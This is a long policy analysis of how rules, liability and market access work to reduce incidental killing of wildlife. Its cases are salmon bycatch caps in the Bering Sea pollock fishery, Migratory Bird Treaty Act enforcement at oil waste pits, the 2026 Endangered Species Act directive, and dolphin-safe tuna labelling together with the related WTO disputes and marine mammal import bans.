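The Bering Sea pollock fishery supplies the fish for fish sticks and McDonald's Filet-O-Fish. Its nets also catch Chinook salmon, which crews may not sell. Many of those salmon would otherwise have returned to rivers in western Alaska, where Indigenous communities depend on them for food.

The fishery now combines a shared cap with incentives for each vessel. Most figures in the table come from the rule that created the caps, which the National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries) published in 2010, a few months before the caps took effect. The average for the last ten years comes from the Associated Press's *The fish behind America’s fish sticks is fuelling a fight* (2026).

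| Period | Chinook caught per year | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 32,482 on average | From 1995, certain areas closed once the catch reached a limit |
| 2002–2007 | 74,067 on average | Same system, with exemptions towards the end |
| 2007 | About 122,000 | Exemptions for vessels that shared data and avoided hotspots |
| 2008 | 20,559 | Same |
| 2009 | 12,414 | Same; in April, regional managers voted for hard caps |
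| Last ten years | About 18,000 on average | Hard caps, in force since 2011 |

The earlier limits closed only part of the fishing grounds, and vessels that joined the industry's hotspot scheme were exempt. The scheme's own reports suggested it reduced bycatch rates, but the worst year on record for bycatch came while it was running. The National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that these measures set no effective upper limit on bycatch.

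Since 2011 the pollock fishery has had two caps on the number of Chinook salmon it catches, 60,000 and 47,591. Officials divide each cap among the parts of the fleet, known as sectors. A sector may use its share of the higher cap only if its vessels join an incentive plan, and it loses that access permanently if it exceeds its share of the lower cap three times in seven years. A sector or cooperative that uses up its salmon allowance must stop fishing for pollock for the rest of the season. The caps fall to 45,000 and 33,318 when fewer than 250,000 Chinook return to three western Alaskan river systems, according to *Salmon Bycatch* by the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends fishing rules for federal waters off Alaska.

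The incentive plans are private contracts that set rewards, penalties or both for individual vessels. Haynie's *The Evolution and Integration of Approaches to Mitigate Chinook Salmon Bycatch* explains why the council wanted them as well as a hard cap. When salmon are scarce, the fleet can stay far below the cap without trying, although this is when each salmon matters most. So the plans must give every vessel a reason to avoid salmon every year, however many there are.

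The rule also put an observer on every vessel and required a count of every salmon. Smaller boats had previously carried observers only 30 per cent of the time. According to one public comment on the rule, over a dozen crew members thought boats delivering to shore had under-reported salmon by an average of 40 per cent. If they were right, the old totals were too low, and the decline since then is larger than the table shows.

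Even so, the caps can't have caused most of that decline. The catch had already fallen by 90 per cent between 2007 and 2009, before the caps existed. The National Marine Fisheries Service did not know why, and suggested a mix of changes in the fish's location, their numbers and the crews' behaviour. The prospect of a cap may have made crews more careful, but Chinook runs in western Alaska also dropped sharply in 2007 and stayed low. The recent average catch of 18,000 is less than a third of the higher cap and just over half of the lowest one. Catches have stayed low, but they have rarely come close enough to the cap for it to be the reason. The incentive plans may have helped, or there may have been fewer salmon to catch.

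### Is the new chum cap too high?

Critics make a similar complaint about chum, a salmon species that the pollock fleet catches in far larger numbers. In February 2026 the council voted 8–3 for the first mandatory limit on chum bycatch. The limit is due to take effect in 2028, but NOAA Fisheries may still reject all or part of it (NOAA Fisheries, 2026).

The limit is 45,000 western Alaska chum a year. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026), about 80 per cent of the chum in the nets come from elsewhere, mostly from Russian and other Asian hatcheries. A cap on all chum might lead crews to avoid the wrong chum and could push them towards Chinook. Officials will use genetic samples to work out how many of the chum come from western Alaska.

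Only fish caught between 10 June and 31 August, in a migration corridor north of the Aleutian Islands, count towards the limit. Each of four sectors has its own share, and boats that deliver to shore have by far the largest, at 31,950. A sector that reaches its share must stay out of half of the corridor until the end of August but can keep fishing in the other half. The limit is therefore weaker than a full hard cap, and the fleet could kill more than 45,000 western Alaska chum without breaking it. The limit doesn't apply in years of very large chum runs on the Yukon River.

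Jamie Goen, who runs a crab fishers' association and voted against the measure, called it "a license to kill 45,000 Western Alaska chum", according to Arctic Focus' *With Western Alaska salmon runs weak, managers set limits* (2026). She argued that the pollock fleet would have lost a negligible amount of fish under a lower cap compared with what river communities have lost. Kawerak, a tribal organisation, called the measure "the illusion of action". SeafoodSource's *Kawerak Tribe argues NPFMC’s corridor closure “fell far short”* (2026) reports that tribal organisations wanted a corridor cap of 50,000 chum of any origin. If a fifth of those came from western Alaska, the fleet could have caught only about 10,000 of the western Alaska chum the council was trying to protect.

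By a rough estimate, the 45,000 limit would restrict fishing in years when the fleet catches many chum, but would be too high to change anything when it catches few. Over the last ten years, the fleet caught an average of 288,000 salmon a year other than Chinook, nearly all of them chum. If a fifth were from western Alaska, and crews caught 80 per cent of those in the corridor, about 46,000 a year would have counted towards the limit. In 2025 the fleet caught only about 151,000 chum, which gives about 24,000 on the same assumptions, and probably fewer because western Alaska's share was low that year.

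The industry replies that its boats had already reduced chum bycatch without a cap, by sharing information and avoiding hotspots. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Western Alaska Chum Salmon Bycatch Limit* (2026) puts the reduction at nearly 95 per cent over four years. That figure may refer only to fish from western Alaska, or to a period that ended before 2025, because it can't describe the fleet's total catch up to 2025. If the 151,000 chum caught that year were the result of a 95 per cent cut, the fleet would have started from about 3 million a year, more than it caught in the whole of the last ten years.

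The industry's other argument is that a tighter cap would do little for the salmon. The council attributes less than 2 per cent of western Alaska chum deaths to bycatch, and says that warmer water appears to be driving the decline. The pollock fishery also provides most of the money for a development programme in 65 western Alaskan villages. The council's findings are a reasonable argument against expecting the cap to restore the runs, but they don't fully address the tribes' complaint. Brian Ridley, who heads an organisation of tribes in Alaska's interior, told the council that Yukon communities had carried the burden of conservation alone for more than 20 years and wanted the pollock fleet to share it.

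Council member Nicole Kimball expects the limit to change how crews fish, according to KNBA (2026). The requirements that come with it may affect fishing more than the number itself, because they make the voluntary avoidance measures compulsory even when catches are far below 45,000. Vessels' tracks could help test her prediction by showing whether crews leave an area after a haul full of chum more often than they did before. A low chum count in 2028 would be weaker evidence, since it could also mean that few chum were there to catch.

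## Does legal liability deter unintended killing?

Gear rules and bycatch caps limit in advance what a fishing crew may do. Under liability, operators can run their business as they like but must pay for the harm afterwards. This is attractive because officials don't need to know the best way to prevent the harm, since the operator has a reason to work it out.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether liability or direct regulation works better. The table applies them to birds that mistake an oil company's waste pit for a pond.

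| Condition | Liability works better if | Birds in an oil pit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Operators know more than officials about the risk | Operators know their own pits, but the remedy (a net) is no secret |
| Ability to pay | The operator can pay for all the harm | A large company can, but the owner of an old pit may have gone out of business |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims notice the harm, know who caused it and will sue | Birds can't sue, and their bodies soon sink |
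| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so the courts seldom get involved | Officials must search thousands of pits for bodies |

The biggest problem with using liability to protect birds is that they can't sue. Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that liability uses what victims know. A pedestrian hit by a car knows that it happened and can often identify the driver, so the state doesn't have to look for accidents. When the victims are ducks, somebody has to find the bodies and decide to act on the ducks' behalf.

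A big enough penalty could in theory make up for the deaths that nobody finds. If h is the harm and q is the chance that the operator is held liable for it, the penalty should be h ÷ q. An operator held liable for one death in 50 should pay 50 times the harm for that death. This only works if the operator can afford the penalty and somebody can put a value on the death of a duck. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) concludes that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together, because regulators know too little about the risks and some operators escape liability.

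### From hunters to oil companies

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act is a good test, because for long periods the US government used it to punish companies for killing birds by accident. Congress passed it in 1918 to carry out a treaty with Great Britain, which was acting for Canada. The Act makes it a crime to hunt, take, capture or kill a migratory bird "by any means whatever" without permission. It covers most bird species in the United States.

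For an ordinary violation, the maximum penalty is a $15,000 fine and six months in prison. *Investigation of Migratory Bird Mortality in Arkansas Oil Pits* (Wood and Harrod, 2000) explains that liability is strict, so prosecutors don't have to prove that an oil producer knew its oil was killing birds.

For decades the government used the Act mainly against hunters and traders. In the 1970s prosecutors began to charge companies as well, including oil companies in Colorado whose waste pits had killed birds. In *United States v. FMC Corporation* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a pesticide manufacturer whose wastewater pond had poisoned birds, although the company hadn't known that the water was lethal. Prosecutors later charged power companies, and in 1999 a judge in Colorado let a case proceed against the Moon Lake Electric Association, an electricity cooperative that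 had not fitted inexpensive protection to poles where eagles and hawks were being electrocuted.

The first criminal case against a wind company came in 2013, when Duke Energy's renewables business agreed to pay $1 million over the deaths of 14 golden eagles and 149 other birds at two Wyoming wind farms. In 2022 ESI Energy, another wind company, agreed to pay more than $8 million after at least 150 eagles had died at its sites.

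The largest penalty followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP pleaded guilty to several crimes and paid $100 million for violating the bird treaty act. In a study described by Audubon, three researchers estimated that the spill killed up to 800,000 coastal birds. At the upper estimate, BP paid about $125 per bird, half the $250 per bird that an Arkansas oil producer would have paid for a few dead ducks in a pit. BP's other penalties and damages came to tens of billions of dollars, so the bird penalty can't have added much to its reasons for avoiding another spill.

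Appeal courts disagree about whether the Act covers accidents. In 2010 the court for a group of western and plains states held that it does, in a case about birds trapped in oilfield equipment in Kansas. But the court overturned one conviction because the operator had no warning that the equipment could kill birds. In 2015 the court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that "taking" a bird means doing something to it deliberately, and overturned the conviction of the oil refiner CITGO, whose open tanks had killed birds. Two other appeal courts had earlier refused to apply the Act to logging that destroyed nests or habitat, though they did not rule out all liability for accidents.

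### Five reversals in eight years

Since 2017 the law has depended mostly on who is president. The dates in the table come from *Migratory Bird Treaty Act*, a tracker kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Interior Department oversees the Fish and Wildlife Service, which investigates bird deaths.

| Date | What happened | Was accidental killing a crime, under federal policy? |
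|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The outgoing Obama administration issued a legal opinion | Yes |
| December 2017 | The Trump administration replaced it | No |
| August 2020 | A federal judge in New York annulled the 2017 replacement | Yes |
| March 2021 | The Biden administration withdrew the annulled opinion, but a Trump-era regulation to the same effect came into force | No |
| December 2021 | The Biden administration's repeal of that regulation took effect | Yes |
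| April 2025 | The second Trump administration restored the December 2017 opinion | No, except in part of New York |

The US Department of the Interior's *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025) restored an earlier opinion that limits the Migratory Bird Treaty Act to actions intended to take or kill birds, their nests or their eggs. In it, the department's acting chief lawyer argued that the Biden administration had dropped the earlier opinion before an appeal court could review it properly. The restored opinion does not apply in the district of the judge who annulled it.

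None of these changes altered the statute, so a company can't be sure that deaths it causes today will go unpunished. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, and a new administration could take office in that time. A company deciding whether to buy a net that lasts for years also has to consider who might enforce the law later. Lifting the threat of prosecution therefore lowers the chance of punishment, but probably not to zero.

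### What happened at the oil pits?

Oil pits are the best place to look for a deterrent effect, because prosecutors threatened many companies and the remedy was simple. Oil comes out of the ground mixed with salty water. Companies used to leave the mixture in open pits or tanks, where the oil rises to the surface. Ducks land on it, and insects stuck in it attract songbirds, which attract hawks and owls. A net over the pit keeps most birds out.

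In *Bird Kills in Contained Oil*, Lee (1990) describes a campaign he worked on as a federal wildlife officer in New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas. An earlier survey had estimated that 5,649 pits in south-eastern New Mexico killed 225,000 birds a year. Lee put the total for the three states at well over 300,000, including about 100,000 ducks, more than hunters legally killed there.

In Texas, negotiations with state and federal officials had already stopped much of the dumping of oily water into large natural basins by 1978, without any prosecutions. But producers switched to smaller pits that were harder to spot, and Lee considered the problem just as serious as before.

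The new campaign began in November 1988, when federal officials warned companies to clean up or cover their pits and gave them time to do so by agreeing not to prosecute for violations found before October 1989. By the deadline, most major companies and many smaller ones had complied to some extent, but they had dealt with only a small proportion of the dangerous sites.

New Mexico did much better. Its oil regulator made companies cover all pits and any tank more than 4.87 metres across. By spring 1990 companies had removed or covered more than 90 per cent of the facilities that were killing birds in November 1988. The state rule could explain most of this, but companies also covered some smaller tanks, and most open tanks were too small for the rule to apply. Those companies still faced the threat of federal prosecution, so this is some of the better evidence that liability had an effect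 of its own. Lee doesn't say how many small tanks they covered.

Federal agents prosecuted nobody in New Mexico, where they had to warn an operator about the first dead bird and find another before bringing a case. Every operator they warned complied. They brought charges in Oklahoma and Texas, and all the companies settled. A typical Oklahoma settlement was $400 per violation and $100 per bird, plus forensic costs. By the time Lee wrote, more than 50 companies had paid about $50,000 in total, or less than $1,000 each on average. The total was about 17 cents for every bird the pits were killing in a year.

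Such small fines probably didn't frighten oil companies, any more than a $300 fine would frighten the owner of a shrimp trawler. But each company also had to promise to make all its facilities safe, including those where nobody had found a bird, which made the real punishment much larger than the fine. Lee thought that public interest, created by extensive news coverage, had driven the campaign more than anything else. The Tulsa Tribune reported that Phillips Petroleum had screened several large ponds and that Kerr-McGee, Texaco and ARCO were closing theirs. The companies may have cared more about their reputations than about the penalties.

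### Warnings, inspections and hidden bodies

A later campaign in six western states shows more clearly how operators responded when they expected an inspection. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Oil and Gas Environmental Assessment Effort 1996* (2003), officials from several agencies flew over thousands of pits and identified 516 sites that looked dangerous. Operators got at least 30 days' notice of most inspections. Inspectors visited 475 sites and found no problems at 185 (39 per cent). The agency credits operators with fixing these sites before inspectors arrived, although some may have looked worse from the air than they were.

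Many others did too little or nothing. Inspectors found oil on 411 of the 802 pits they examined, and dead birds at 40 sites. They found more problems on the few unannounced inspections, but officials had mostly chosen those sites because they suspected repeat offenders.

The EPA says that neither the Migratory Bird Treaty Act nor the Endangered Species Act lets officials order an operator to redesign a dangerous pit. Officials had to use waste and water pollution laws for that. High Country News describes a Wyoming case in which the EPA fined Texaco and four other companies $300,000 and ordered a clean-up that could cost $8.9 million, about 30 times the fine. If the companies obeyed the order, the site was certain to become safer, which a fine alone would not guarantee.

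Liability for each dead animal can fail when the company responsible is defunct or unknown, as happened in Arkansas. Officials spotted 95 suspicious sites from the air in May 1999, then wrote to more than 300 oil producers and waited at least 60 days. Wood and Harrod report that 13 of the sites had been closed by October, perhaps because of the letter. Investigators found exposed oil at 63 others, and dead or trapped birds at 19 of those. They could link only nine of the 19 to an active or identifiable producer, so no company could be held liable for the other ten.

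When investigators returned in February 2000, they found signs that some producers had been removing dead birds. At one site, somebody had felled trees onto some of the bodies and covered the rest with branches. When the penalty is $250 for each bird an agent finds, hiding dead birds may be cheaper than preventing their deaths. A rule requiring nets avoids this problem because an inspector can check for a net whether or not any birds have died.

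### Did fewer birds die?

Bird deaths at oil pits probably fell, but nobody knows by how much. Birding Wire's *Feds* (2013) cites a government document estimating that deaths fell from 2 million a year in 1997 to between 500,000 and 1 million. If this were right, it would be one of the largest recorded successes in reducing incidental harm.

The starting figure is very weak. Ramirez (1999), in *Fatal Attraction*, attributes it to a single federal agent and says it covered oil and mining ponds in the western United States. The later estimate, from 2006, covered oilfield pits and waste disposal sites but not mining ponds, which could explain some of the apparent decline. Wildfowl magazine reports that Ramirez, a federal contaminants specialist, thought the problem had improved somewhat "but not by much".

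Counting dead birds doesn't settle the question either, because the bodies tend to sink or dissolve within about four days. A pit that looks clean may have killed hundreds of birds during the last migration.

*Migratory Bird Mortality in Oil and Gas Facilities* (Ramirez, 2013) reports on inspections in eight states between 2007 and 2010. Ordinary oil production pits, the main target of earlier campaigns, accounted for 5 per cent or less of the dead birds. About half came from small open tanks used to remove water from natural gas, and another 24 per cent from pits beside drilling rigs, which companies didn't usually net. This is what we would expect if netting worked where companies used it but they overlooked other hazards. However, inspectors can also see a dead bird much more easily in a tank 2 metres wide than in a large pit.

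Liability may have helped to reveal that birds were dying in tanks. In 2009 one Wyoming company found dead birds in its tanks and voluntarily reported the deaths. Its staff then checked 4,255 sites, and operators covered the openings with nets or wire mesh. A company has a reason to look for dead birds if it expects prosecutors to be lenient when it reports them, although this one may have had other motives.

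There is little evidence on what companies did once the government lifted the threat of liability. There seem to be no counts of deaths or nets from before and after December 2017. The best-known example involves the state of Virginia, which was expanding a bridge and tunnel that would destroy the nesting ground of about 25,000 seabirds. Officials were considering an artificial island to replace it. According to the New York Times, the Trump administration told them in 2018 that such measures were now voluntary, and they stopped planning the island. In 2020, after the story became public, the state prepared another nesting site nearby.

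One case can't show what thousands of companies did. Many oil companies already had nets, and state rules still required some of them, so a change in federal policy might take years to affect the number of deaths. Texas would be a good place to test the effect of liability, because the appeals court's ruling has protected companies there since 2015. If liability matters, nets in Texas should have fallen into worse repair than those in states where prosecutors could still bring charges, at least until the end of 2017.

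### Is it fair to punish accidents?

Industry argues that the old policy made criminals of people who had done nothing unusual. Birds fly into windows, cars and power lines every day, and cats kill enormous numbers of them. If every such death is a crime, nearly everybody is guilty and prosecutors can choose whom to charge. The court that acquitted CITGO found this argument persuasive. A wind company may also have no practical way to prevent every death once its turbines are running.

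The government's treatment of wind farms makes the complaint about arbitrary enforcement more convincing. In July 2025, three months after deciding that the Act doesn't cover accidents, the Interior Department announced it would review bird deaths at wind projects and consider whether they counted as "incidental" takings. Harvard EELP notes the apparent conflict with the department's legal opinion.

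But deaths that careful operation can't prevent can usually be prevented in some other way. Suppose a turbine will kill one eagle a year however carefully the company runs it. A penalty may still lead the company to build fewer turbines or put them somewhere else. Shavell makes this point about strict liability in general. A negligence rule, by contrast, gives a careful operator too little reason to limit the activity itself. However, a fee for each death could have the same effect as a penalty without a criminal conviction.

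Conservationists reply that the government never tried to prosecute everybody. The record at the oil pits supports this. Agents in New Mexico and Arkansas warned operators before bringing cases and asked for little more than a net. In 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service also told its staff that companies following good practice would not be a priority for enforcement. This policy was close to a negligence rule, but companies had to trust officials to follow it.

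Critics' more basic objection is that a law against only deliberate killing does not restrain indifferent actors. An oil company has no wish to kill ducks, so it can let thousands die in an open pit without breaking such a law. In January 2018 a bipartisan group of former Interior officials, including five former directors of the Fish and Wildlife Service, asked the department to suspend its new policy.

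The industry's argument is much stronger for windows and well-sited turbines than for oil pits, where companies could prevent most deaths cheaply. A permit system could treat these cases differently by protecting companies that take specified precautions. The Biden administration began work on one but withdrew its draft from White House review in 2023, and the Trump administration abandoned it in April 2025. A bill introduced in the House in 2024 would have created permits and civil penalties.

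### Endangered species lose the same protection

On 14 September 2026, Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, applied similar reasoning to the Endangered Species Act. This law prohibits the "take" of endangered animals, which includes killing, capturing and harassing them. *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (Brown, 2026) reports that under the directive, a killing is illegal only if somebody intentionally targets the animal. The service had previously held people liable even for accidents.

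SeafoodSource's *Internal memo shows Trump administration’s plan to allow accidental killing of endangered* calls this a plan, but Nesvik had already sent the directive to staff. He signed it without public comment on the day the repeal of the Act's regulatory definition of "harm" took effect, according to *Trump Administration to Legalize Killing of Endangered Species* (Pattiz, 2026). That definition had covered habitat destruction that killed or injured wildlife.

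The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) quotes the memo's examples of what does not count as "taking" an animal. A ship does not take a whale by accidentally hitting it, and a logger does not take the bats in a tree by felling it, unless the purpose is to kill or capture them. Under the memo, this is true even if the deaths are foreseen. Experts told Brown that timber companies could log a forest even if they knew the work could kill endangered birds.

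The wording of the Act gives opponents a strong argument. In 1982 Congress created permits for take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity. Such permits would seem unnecessary if accidental killing had already been legal.

The directive could also affect fishing. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) says NOAA Fisheries has issued a similar memo. US shrimpers must use turtle excluders to be exempt from the ban on taking turtles. If catching a turtle by accident no longer counts as take, they may not need the exemption, but the excluder rules remain in force unless the agency repeals them.

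In July 2026 several environmental groups sued over the repeal of the "harm" definition, according to Law360's *ESA 'Harm' Rollback Defies 50-Year Precedent, Groups Say*. On 1 October the Center for Biological Diversity and its allies asked a court in Seattle to let them challenge Nesvik's directive too. No court seems to have ruled on the directive by early December.

In the meantime, companies still face the threat of liability. The Endangered Species Act, unlike the bird treaty act, lets private citizens sue people who violate it, and judges don't have to accept the government's reading. The same month that Nesvik signed his directive, two conservation groups suing the Interior Department and others on behalf of a river's bull trout persuaded a federal judge in Montana to restrict water diversions when the river runs low. Law360's *Mont. Judge Halts DOI River Diversions Over Bull Trout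 Harm* reports that the judge found the diversions likely to harm the fish.

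## Did public pressure and market access achieve what law could not?

The power of American courts to restrain American companies doesn't extend to how a Mexican captain fishes for tuna. This was a serious gap by 1989, because foreign vessels were responsible for most of the dolphin deaths in the eastern Pacific tuna fishery. The United States could, however, control whether those vessels' tuna reached American shops.

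### The boycott and the label

In the late 1980s observers sailed on 40 to 50 per cent of trips by non-US tuna vessels, enough to estimate reliably how many dolphins the foreign fleet killed. According to Ballance and colleagues, an activist working undercover on a Panamanian vessel in 1987 filmed dolphins dying in the fishery, and US national television showed the footage. In *The Tuna Dolphin Tragedy*, published by the campaign group Earth Island Institute, Mulhern names the activist as the biologist Samuel LaBudde and dates the voyage to 1988.

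Environmental groups called for a consumer boycott and a labelling law. In April 1990 the three largest US canners, Star-Kist, Chicken of the Sea and Bumble Bee, announced that they would no longer buy tuna caught with dolphins. Later that year Congress defined "dolphin safe" in law. A can could carry the label only if the vessel had set no nets around dolphins during the trip and an observer had confirmed it. Vessels too small to fish in this way were exempt. In February 1991 the United States banned tuna from Mexico, and bans on eleven other countries followed.

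The label was voluntary, but campaigners pressed the big retailers to require it, which in practice kept tuna without the label out of the US market. For a foreign tuna company, S in the first section's sum (the value of lost sales) had been small, but within a year it included most of what the company could have earned in the United States. Campaigners didn't have to persuade every shopper to read labels, because a few canners and retailers decided what went on the shelves.

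Mexico wanted a free-trade agreement with the United States, and in September 1991 it announced a dolphin protection plan backed by criminal penalties. The following year, the fishing nations signed the La Jolla Agreement, which limited dolphin deaths for each vessel. Ballance and colleagues say the nations accepted that agreement, and observers on every large vessel, because they wanted to get back into the US market. In 1995 twelve nations, including the United States, signed the Declaration of Panama, promising to make the commitments binding. Some of them expected Congress in return to end the embargoes and allow the label on their tuna from any set in which no dolphin died.

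Training, observers and vessel limits also contributed to the sharp fall in dolphin deaths that Mulhern credits to the label. Much of the foreign fleet kept setting nets around dolphins, and tuna caught that way couldn't carry the label however few dolphins died. The label and the embargoes probably influenced those vessels mainly by giving their governments a reason to negotiate. Law was also part of this market pressure, because Congress had enacted the embargoes and defined the label by statute.

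### What should "dolphin safe" mean?

In 1997 Congress agreed to relax the standard for the "dolphin safe" label, but only if research showed that chasing and encircling dolphins had no significant adverse impact on the depleted populations. If the chase itself was harmful, the label would mislead shoppers even when every dolphin left the net alive.

Government scientists reported in 2002 that the two depleted dolphin populations were not recovering as expected, and that the tuna fishery might be affecting them beyond the recorded deaths. On 31 December the Secretary of Commerce nevertheless found no significant adverse effect, which changed the definition of "dolphin-safe". Environmental groups sued the same day. A federal court suspended the change in April 2003, and in 2004 it ordered the government to keep the old definition because the Secretary had repeatedly failed to follow Congress's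 instructions.

The countries in the dolphin agreement created their own label in 2001. It covers tuna from any set in which the observer sees no dolphin killed or seriously injured. The crew stores that tuna in separate wells, and paperwork accompanies it to market. Tuna with this label can't be sold as dolphin safe in the United States.

The two labels reward different behaviour. Suppose that labelled tuna sells for 100 a tonne more than unlabelled tuna, and that a vessel catches 1,000 tonnes on a trip, at 20 tonnes a set. Under the US label, a captain who sets on dolphins even once loses the whole trip's premium of 100,000. After that, he loses nothing more by making another 30 dolphin sets, or by killing dolphins in them. Under the international label, he loses 2,000 for each set that kills a dolphin, and nothing for the others. This gives him a reason to be careful in every set, but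 no reason to avoid setting on dolphins. It also gives him a financial reason to hope that the observer misses a death.

This is why other governments objected to the strict label. They thought the US was retreating from what it had promised in Panama, and some feared that countries would lose interest in the dolphin agreement if careful fishing brought them no sales. The label might then have led to more dolphin deaths. So far this hasn't happened. The US definition never changed, yet recorded deaths have stayed at around a thousand or less in most years since 2000. Captains face penalties for killing dolphins under the vessel limits whether or not they can use the label, and the fleet has found other buyers.

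The case for the strict label now depends largely on harm that observers can't count, such as calves that lose their mothers during the chase. If that harm is small, the international label gives better incentives to crews who will set nets around dolphins anyway.

Four Mexican companies, representing more than 90 per cent of the country's yellowfin and skipjack tuna industry, took another route to the market. They formed an alliance in 2014, which in 2017 won certification from the Marine Stewardship Council, a non-profit organisation whose label is meant to identify sustainable seafood. The assessors relied on the fact that every vessel carried an observer and its crew aimed to release all captured dolphins alive. Certification required the companies to commit significant funding to an international survey of the dolphin populations. They and the Mexican government paid for a trial survey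 in 2019, but a full one has not followed. The companies benefited from the certificate without having to wait for the survey, which depended on an agreement among governments that had already failed to find the money.

### Trade rulings from 1991 to 2018

Mexico challenged the US embargo under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade. A panel ruled in Mexico's favour in 1991, but Mexico agreed not to press for formal adoption of the ruling. A second panel ruled against the United States in 1994. *Dolphins and Tuna* (1994) reports that the US trade representative, Mickey Kantor, responded by saying he would ask for a new hearing at which non-governmental organisations could speak.

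The central question in both cases was whether a country may restrict a product because of how it was made. Tuna caught with dolphins is physically the same as any other tuna. Sifonios and Ziegler explain in *Tuna – Dolphin Forever* that trade panels took a very strict line against such restrictions at the end of the GATT era, but that the approach changed considerably under GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

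In 2008 Mexico challenged the US dolphin-safe tuna label at the WTO. Third World Network reports that in September 2011 a panel found the label more restrictive than necessary. The WTO ruled against the United States again in 2012, because tuna from other oceans could carry the label without meeting the strict requirements that applied in the eastern Pacific. The United States tightened its rules for other oceans in 2013, lost again in 2015 and tightened them further in 2016. In 2017 the WTO authorised Mexico to impose trade sanctions worth $163 million a year until the label complied with WTO rules.

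That October, two WTO panels accepted the 2016 rules. *US "dolphin-safe" tuna labelling regime held to be WTO-consistent* (Raja, 2017) reports that the panels found the rules still broke GATT's provisions on equal treatment, but that an exception for conservation justified them. The WTO's appeal judges dismissed Mexico's remaining arguments in December 2018, according to *United States Secures Final Win in Tuna / Dolphin-Safe Labeling Dispute with Mexico* (USTR, 2018).

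Mexico had a reasonable grievance. It said it had reduced dolphin deaths to minimal levels (Reuters, *Mexico loses 10-year WTO battle over U.S. tuna labeling*, 2018), yet its fleet faced paperwork and observers that fleets elsewhere did not. But according to USTR's *In Major Win, U.S. Rights Vindicated After Years of Litigation with Mexico*, the WTO never accepted that setting nets around dolphins is "dolphin safe". The United States could therefore satisfy the judges by tightening its rules for other fleets, without relaxing them for Mexico's.

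### From shrimp to all seafood

The United States also uses market access to protect sea turtles. Since 1989 its law has barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm them, unless the exporting country protects turtles about as well as the United States does. For most countries with shrimp trawlers, this means requiring turtle excluders. Four Asian countries complained to the WTO, which ruled in 1998 that conservation was a legitimate aim but that the United States had applied the law unfairly, giving Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries only a few months. In 2001 the WTO accepted a more flexible version.

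Inspectors can measure an excluder, but the import rule for marine mammals is much harder to apply because officials must judge a country's whole system for limiting bycatch. The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 banned imports of fish caught in ways that kill more marine mammals than US standards allow, but the government did not fully implement the ban for more than 50 years. In *Opinion and Order*, a ruling of the US Court of International Trade, Katzmann (2026) traces how litigation forced it to. After a petition in 2008 and a lawsuit in 2014, the government issued a detailed rule in 2016. It gave exporters a "one-time only" exemption of five years, then extended it three times. Environmental groups sued again in 2024 and won a settlement with fixed deadlines, and the import bans took effect on 1 January 2026.

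Environmentalists had an unusual ally in the US fishing industry. The industry supported the rule because it wanted foreign competitors to meet the same standards, according to an official decision memo, *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings* (Cole, 2025). A fisher indifferent to dolphins can still gain from a law that makes rivals protect them. When the government announced the bans, the head of NOAA Fisheries called them a win for American workers as well as marine ecosystems, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Bans on Certain Foreign Fish Imports Could Help Conserve Marine Mammals*.

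Officials assessed about 2,500 fisheries in 135 countries and refused 240 in 46 countries. NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations* lists ten countries that remain completely shut out, including Russia, Venezuela and Namibia. Four never applied. Another 32 countries, including China, Mexico, Peru and South Korea, lost access for only some of their fisheries.

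Approval may be weak evidence that a fishery protects marine mammals. Many governments had never dealt with marine mammal bycatch before. Cole reports that a country without its own surveys could pick population figures from a table the agency had compiled, and could enter a bycatch limit as "unknown". US standards are uneven too. The country has hundreds of fisheries but six formal plans for reducing marine mammal deaths, which cover 32 populations. In May 2026 environmental groups challenged the approval of fisheries in eight places, including Norway, India and the United Kingdom. The Animal Welfare Institute's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that these fisheries kill more marine mammals than US standards allow.

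Importers have also sued over the refusals, which covered swimming crab from several Asian countries. The refusals would have blocked as much as 89 per cent of US imports of pasteurised blue swimming crab, according to an industry group quoted in SeafoodSource's *US court dismisses NGO lawsuit opposing swimming crab imports* (2026). The group's lawsuit won a delay. In May 2026, after receiving more information, NOAA Fisheries approved the crab fisheries of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam but again refused those of the Philippines.

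### Did anyone abroad fish differently?

It is too early to say whether the 2026 bans have saved any marine mammals. Ireland, Grenada, New Caledonia and Suriname have already reapplied and won approval for all their fisheries. Like the three crab exporters, they may have changed how their crews fish or only improved their paperwork.

An earlier ban on some New Zealand fish had discouraging results. In 2022 a US court ordered a ban on imports from net fisheries operating in the range of the Māui dolphin, a very rare animal found off the west coast of the North Island. The ban lasted about 17 months. *Opinion and Order* (Choe-Groves, 2026) records a New Zealand official's statement that the government changed none of its fishing measures in the dolphin's range during the ban. US government lawyers added that no embargo under the Act had ever led to the closure of a foreign fishery.

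The campaigners replied that New Zealand had sped up some protective action when they first petitioned for a ban. They also argued, plausibly, that New Zealand had little reason to do more because it expected the United States to issue a new approval and end the ban, as happened in 2024. The official estimated that a review of the dolphin rules takes about two and a half years, so a 17-month ban was a poor test. A court found the 2024 approval unlawful in 2025, but the agency issued another in March 2026, and in July Judge Choe-Groves declined to block imports while the new case continues.

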